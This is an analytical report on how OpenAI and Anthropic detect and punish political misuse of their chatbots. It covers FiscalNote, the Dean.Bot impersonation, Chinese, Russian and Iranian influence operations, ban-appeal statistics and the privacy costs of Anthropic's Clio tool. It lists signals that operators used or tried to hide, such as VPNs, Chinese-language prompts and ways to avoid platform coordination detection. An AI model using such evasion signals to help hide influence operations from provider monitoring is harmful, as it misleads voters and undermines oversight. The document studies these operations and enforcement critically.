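In two early American cases, the evidence was public. In 2023 FiscalNote, which sells data to lobbyists, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". OpenAI objected, and FiscalNote replaced the passage with a note limiting this use to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". Semafor reported that FiscalNote denied intending to break the rules.

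OpenAI objected to how FiscalNote advertised two products. One, VoterVoice, helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to the other product, SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to advise advocacy groups on the subject lines and links in their emails. Semafor does not report that OpenAI found any prohibited message in FiscalNote's account, so the case shows that OpenAI read a press release but doesn't show that it could detect lobbying.

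OpenAI was then building a classifier to detect bulk political text. It could miss a letter that ChatGPT wrote once and a service like VoterVoice sent to thousands of officials. It could also flag academic research. Cornell University researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators to compare the replies. A request to generate the AI-written half would look much like one from a lobbying campaign.

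In the second case, a super PAC called We Deserve Better hired Delphi, an AI start-up, in January 2024 to build Dean.Bot, which imitated the voice of Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, and talked with voters. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary. The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction* notes that OpenAI had just announced a ban on chatbots that mimic real candidates.

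The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool, but OpenAI's rules prohibited campaigning and unauthorised impersonation even when the user knew it was an AI. OpenAI called the violation "knowing" in a statement quoted by Rappler. Delphi replied that it had mistakenly believed the terms allowed the bot, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024).

OpenAI banned the developer in response to a Washington Post story, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. OpenAI might have found the bot without the newspaper, because a developer normally has to instruct the model to speak as the candidate, and that instruction passes through OpenAI's systems. The bot lasted only a few days, according to GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden*, so few voters can have used it for long.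 Closing a developer's account is a much broader penalty than rejecting an ad, because it can disable products that have nothing to do with politics.

### The China-linked accounts of June 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that the company banned. The first wrote comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The second produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and specified that China's leader, Xi Jinping, must not appear in them.

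Several signals pointed to deception:

- The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China.
- They ordered comments in specific quantities, with character limits and a colloquial tone. In the first cluster, they also requested code to automate logins across several social media platforms.
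- They had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report discussed backup accounts and ways to stop Facebook from noticing that accounts were coordinated. A user in the second cluster called the accounts he or she ran a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform.

OpenAI then found the generated text and images on X, posted by accounts that appeared to be fake. It linked another group of X accounts to the second cluster, although none of them appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. Those accounts claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and they repeatedly reposted the cluster's material. Accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. X appears to have suspended all the accounts that quoted it, independently of OpenAI's findings, which somewhat supports the conclusion that they were fake.

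None of the signals would be enough alone. A Chinese immigrant in Ohio might use a VPN, write prompts in Chinese and ask for help with an English letter about her electricity bill. The argument about data centres was also common. A poll cited in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* found that 32% of Americans opposed having data centres in their area. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said "the debate existed already" when the operators joined it.

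A filter based on the message would therefore have blocked many honest critics of OpenAI's own industry. The work reports are much better evidence because the operators described in them what they were doing. OpenAI still could not establish exactly which institution the second group worked for.

Refusals stopped part of the campaign. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it wrote the comments on electricity prices, which look harmless individually.

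### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts from Russia and Iran. In both cases, the users mostly wrote in their own language and connected through VPNs.

The Russian group secretly ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the centre's local employees produced most of its original content and seem to have done honest research without knowing whom they worked for. A check for AI-written propaganda would have found little in their work.

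The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

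In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that a school had held such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it. The press coverage matters because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

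The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles on the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Each request looked like ordinary freelance work. Evidence against one of the journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", came from other companies' records. He claimed to be an American writer, but Instagram's transparency information listed his account as based in Iran.

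His group's articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI may have closed some accounts earlier, but its enforcement was still slow compared with Meta's removal of Hungarian ads, which often took days.

OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels. Its ratings include a third case from 2026, the Burke Institute, a Russia-linked website that published copied academic work and an index of countries' sovereignty:

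| Operation | Rating | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts | 1 | Little or no visible engagement |
| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Burke Institute | Low 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of a real audience |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 | Press coverage in two countries and a politician's response |

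These ratings depend on the material OpenAI managed to trace, so an operation may have spread further than its rating suggests. Follower counts, however, can overstate reach. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may never have seen the articles.

### Few cases of ordinary campaigning

Bot Mutiny reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Most of the cases OpenAI publicises are such operations, and many involve foreign governments or contractors. One possible domestic case is Operation High Five, a network in the Philippines that wrote political comments for Facebook and TikTok. It appears in Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*.

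FiscalNote and Dean.Bot are the clearest cases of openly political domestic use, and both became public before OpenAI acted. OpenAI's 2026 election statement describes its investigations of deceptive activity but gives no example of a campaign losing access for sending too many honest messages. OpenAI could easily have looked into the two congressional candidates who had declared OpenAI subscriptions as advertising expenses.

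Covert operations make sense as the priority because deception does more harm than an openly signed fundraising email. Their operators also leave better evidence, such as false identities and instructions for avoiding detection. But if OpenAI rarely acts against open campaigns, its rule on scaled campaign messaging depends mostly on ChatGPT's inconsistent refusals and on users choosing to comply. Anthropic did police ordinary campaigning in 2024, but its published total doesn't show how it found the violations or how many of its actions were mistaken.

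Bans also don't keep determined operators away. In 2024 OpenAI exposed an operation it called "Stop News". A year later it banned more of the operation's accounts and reported that the operation was also making videos with other companies' tools (*Operation "Stop News"*, 2025).

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the outcome of appeals, but does not break down either by policy. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

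So about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the previous half-year, about 3% did (1,700 of 52,000), according to Anthropic data reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users. In the second half of 2024, about 4% did (1,500 of 36,000), according to Anthropic (2025). The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or that it became better at correcting them.

These figures allow only a loose estimate of precision. If every overturned ban was a mistake and every other ban was right, 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, 11% were wrong, or about 1.2 million. The first estimate is too low, since some innocent users give up and reviewers can reject a valid appeal. The second is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal and spammers can open new accounts. Some appeals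 may also concern bans from an earlier period.

Even with an exact figure, we would learn almost nothing about political enforcement. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including repeated violations of its usage policy and registration from an unsupported country. It took about 100 election-related actions in all of 2024, some of them only warnings, and banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of that year. All of the election-related actions could have been wrong without visibly changing the overall rate.

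OpenAI's June 2026 report doesn't include a precision figure, the number of accounts the company banned, or the number it investigated and cleared. The overview of Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act describes how the company's classifiers work but includes no error rate for political use.

The subject of a report sometimes responds publicly, as the Burke Institute did when it disputed Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that the institute did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, although the institute's website still claimed the partnership. Outsiders could check at least that fact, but they have nothing to check when a company closes a local campaigner's account without announcing it.

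Meta's ad library gave outsiders far more information. Le Pochat and colleagues used it to count both the ads Meta wrongly flagged and the ones it missed. For ChatGPT, outsiders can judge whether the social media posts in OpenAI's screenshots seem coordinated. But they can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the text or that the same people controlled the banned accounts, and they can't search for operations that OpenAI overlooked.

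An AI company could let independent reviewers examine a random sample of political bans in confidence, since it can't put private conversations in a public archive. With 300 cases, the same number as in the Facebook audit, they could estimate the share of bans that were mistakes to within about six percentage points. Finding missed violations would be much more intrusive, because reviewers would also have to read conversations that nobody had flagged.

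### Clio and the cost to privacy

Anthropic's tool Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", lets staff study how people use Claude without reading each conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A model first extracts a short description of each chat, such as what the user requested, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar chats, summarises each group and removes groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text contains names or other direct identifiers.

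Clio's minimum group size protects people's privacy but can also hide misuse. If 40 chats are about fake residents of one town, Clio may drop the group before anyone sees it. A lower minimum might reveal the operation, but it would also reveal that a few people in another town had been asking how to organise a strike.

*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details may still survive several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and that a summary can expose a community without identifying any individual in it. Anthropic regularly audits the safeguards. Even when Clio works perfectly, its summaries describe groups of chats, so investigators need an account's own records to prove that a particular user broke a rule.

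Most people whose conversations a company scans have done nothing wrong, as the tiny share of violations in Anthropic's midterm sample suggests. Automated scanning is less intrusive than having an employee read the text, but people may still hesitate to ask about abortion, asylum or a protest if they know an investigator could read their conversation if it is flagged.

The risk is greatest for people who have good reasons to hide. A dissident in Russia who writes for foreign newspapers under a pen name may use a VPN to reach ChatGPT and ask in Russian for polished English articles and pitches to editors. Her account would look much like those behind the seven invented Iranian journalists. OpenAI could close it under its rules, because it doesn't allow access from Russia, but it would be wrong to count her as part of an influence operation. To tell the difference, an investigator might have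 to read the messages she most needs to keep private.

Reading more conversations improves accuracy only if they contain the missing fact. If a campaign sends a mass mailing with other software, its conversations may not mention it. OpenAI also lets campaigns use ChatGPT for planning and internal briefings, so staff who searched more closely for mass messaging would also read parties' strategy papers, often without finding out whether anyone had broken the rule.

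Reading an account closely is easier to justify when other evidence already points to a covert operation. Fake accounts on X, or a journalist whose stated location is false, can give investigators reason to examine particular ChatGPT accounts. What they find can clear a user as well as incriminate one.
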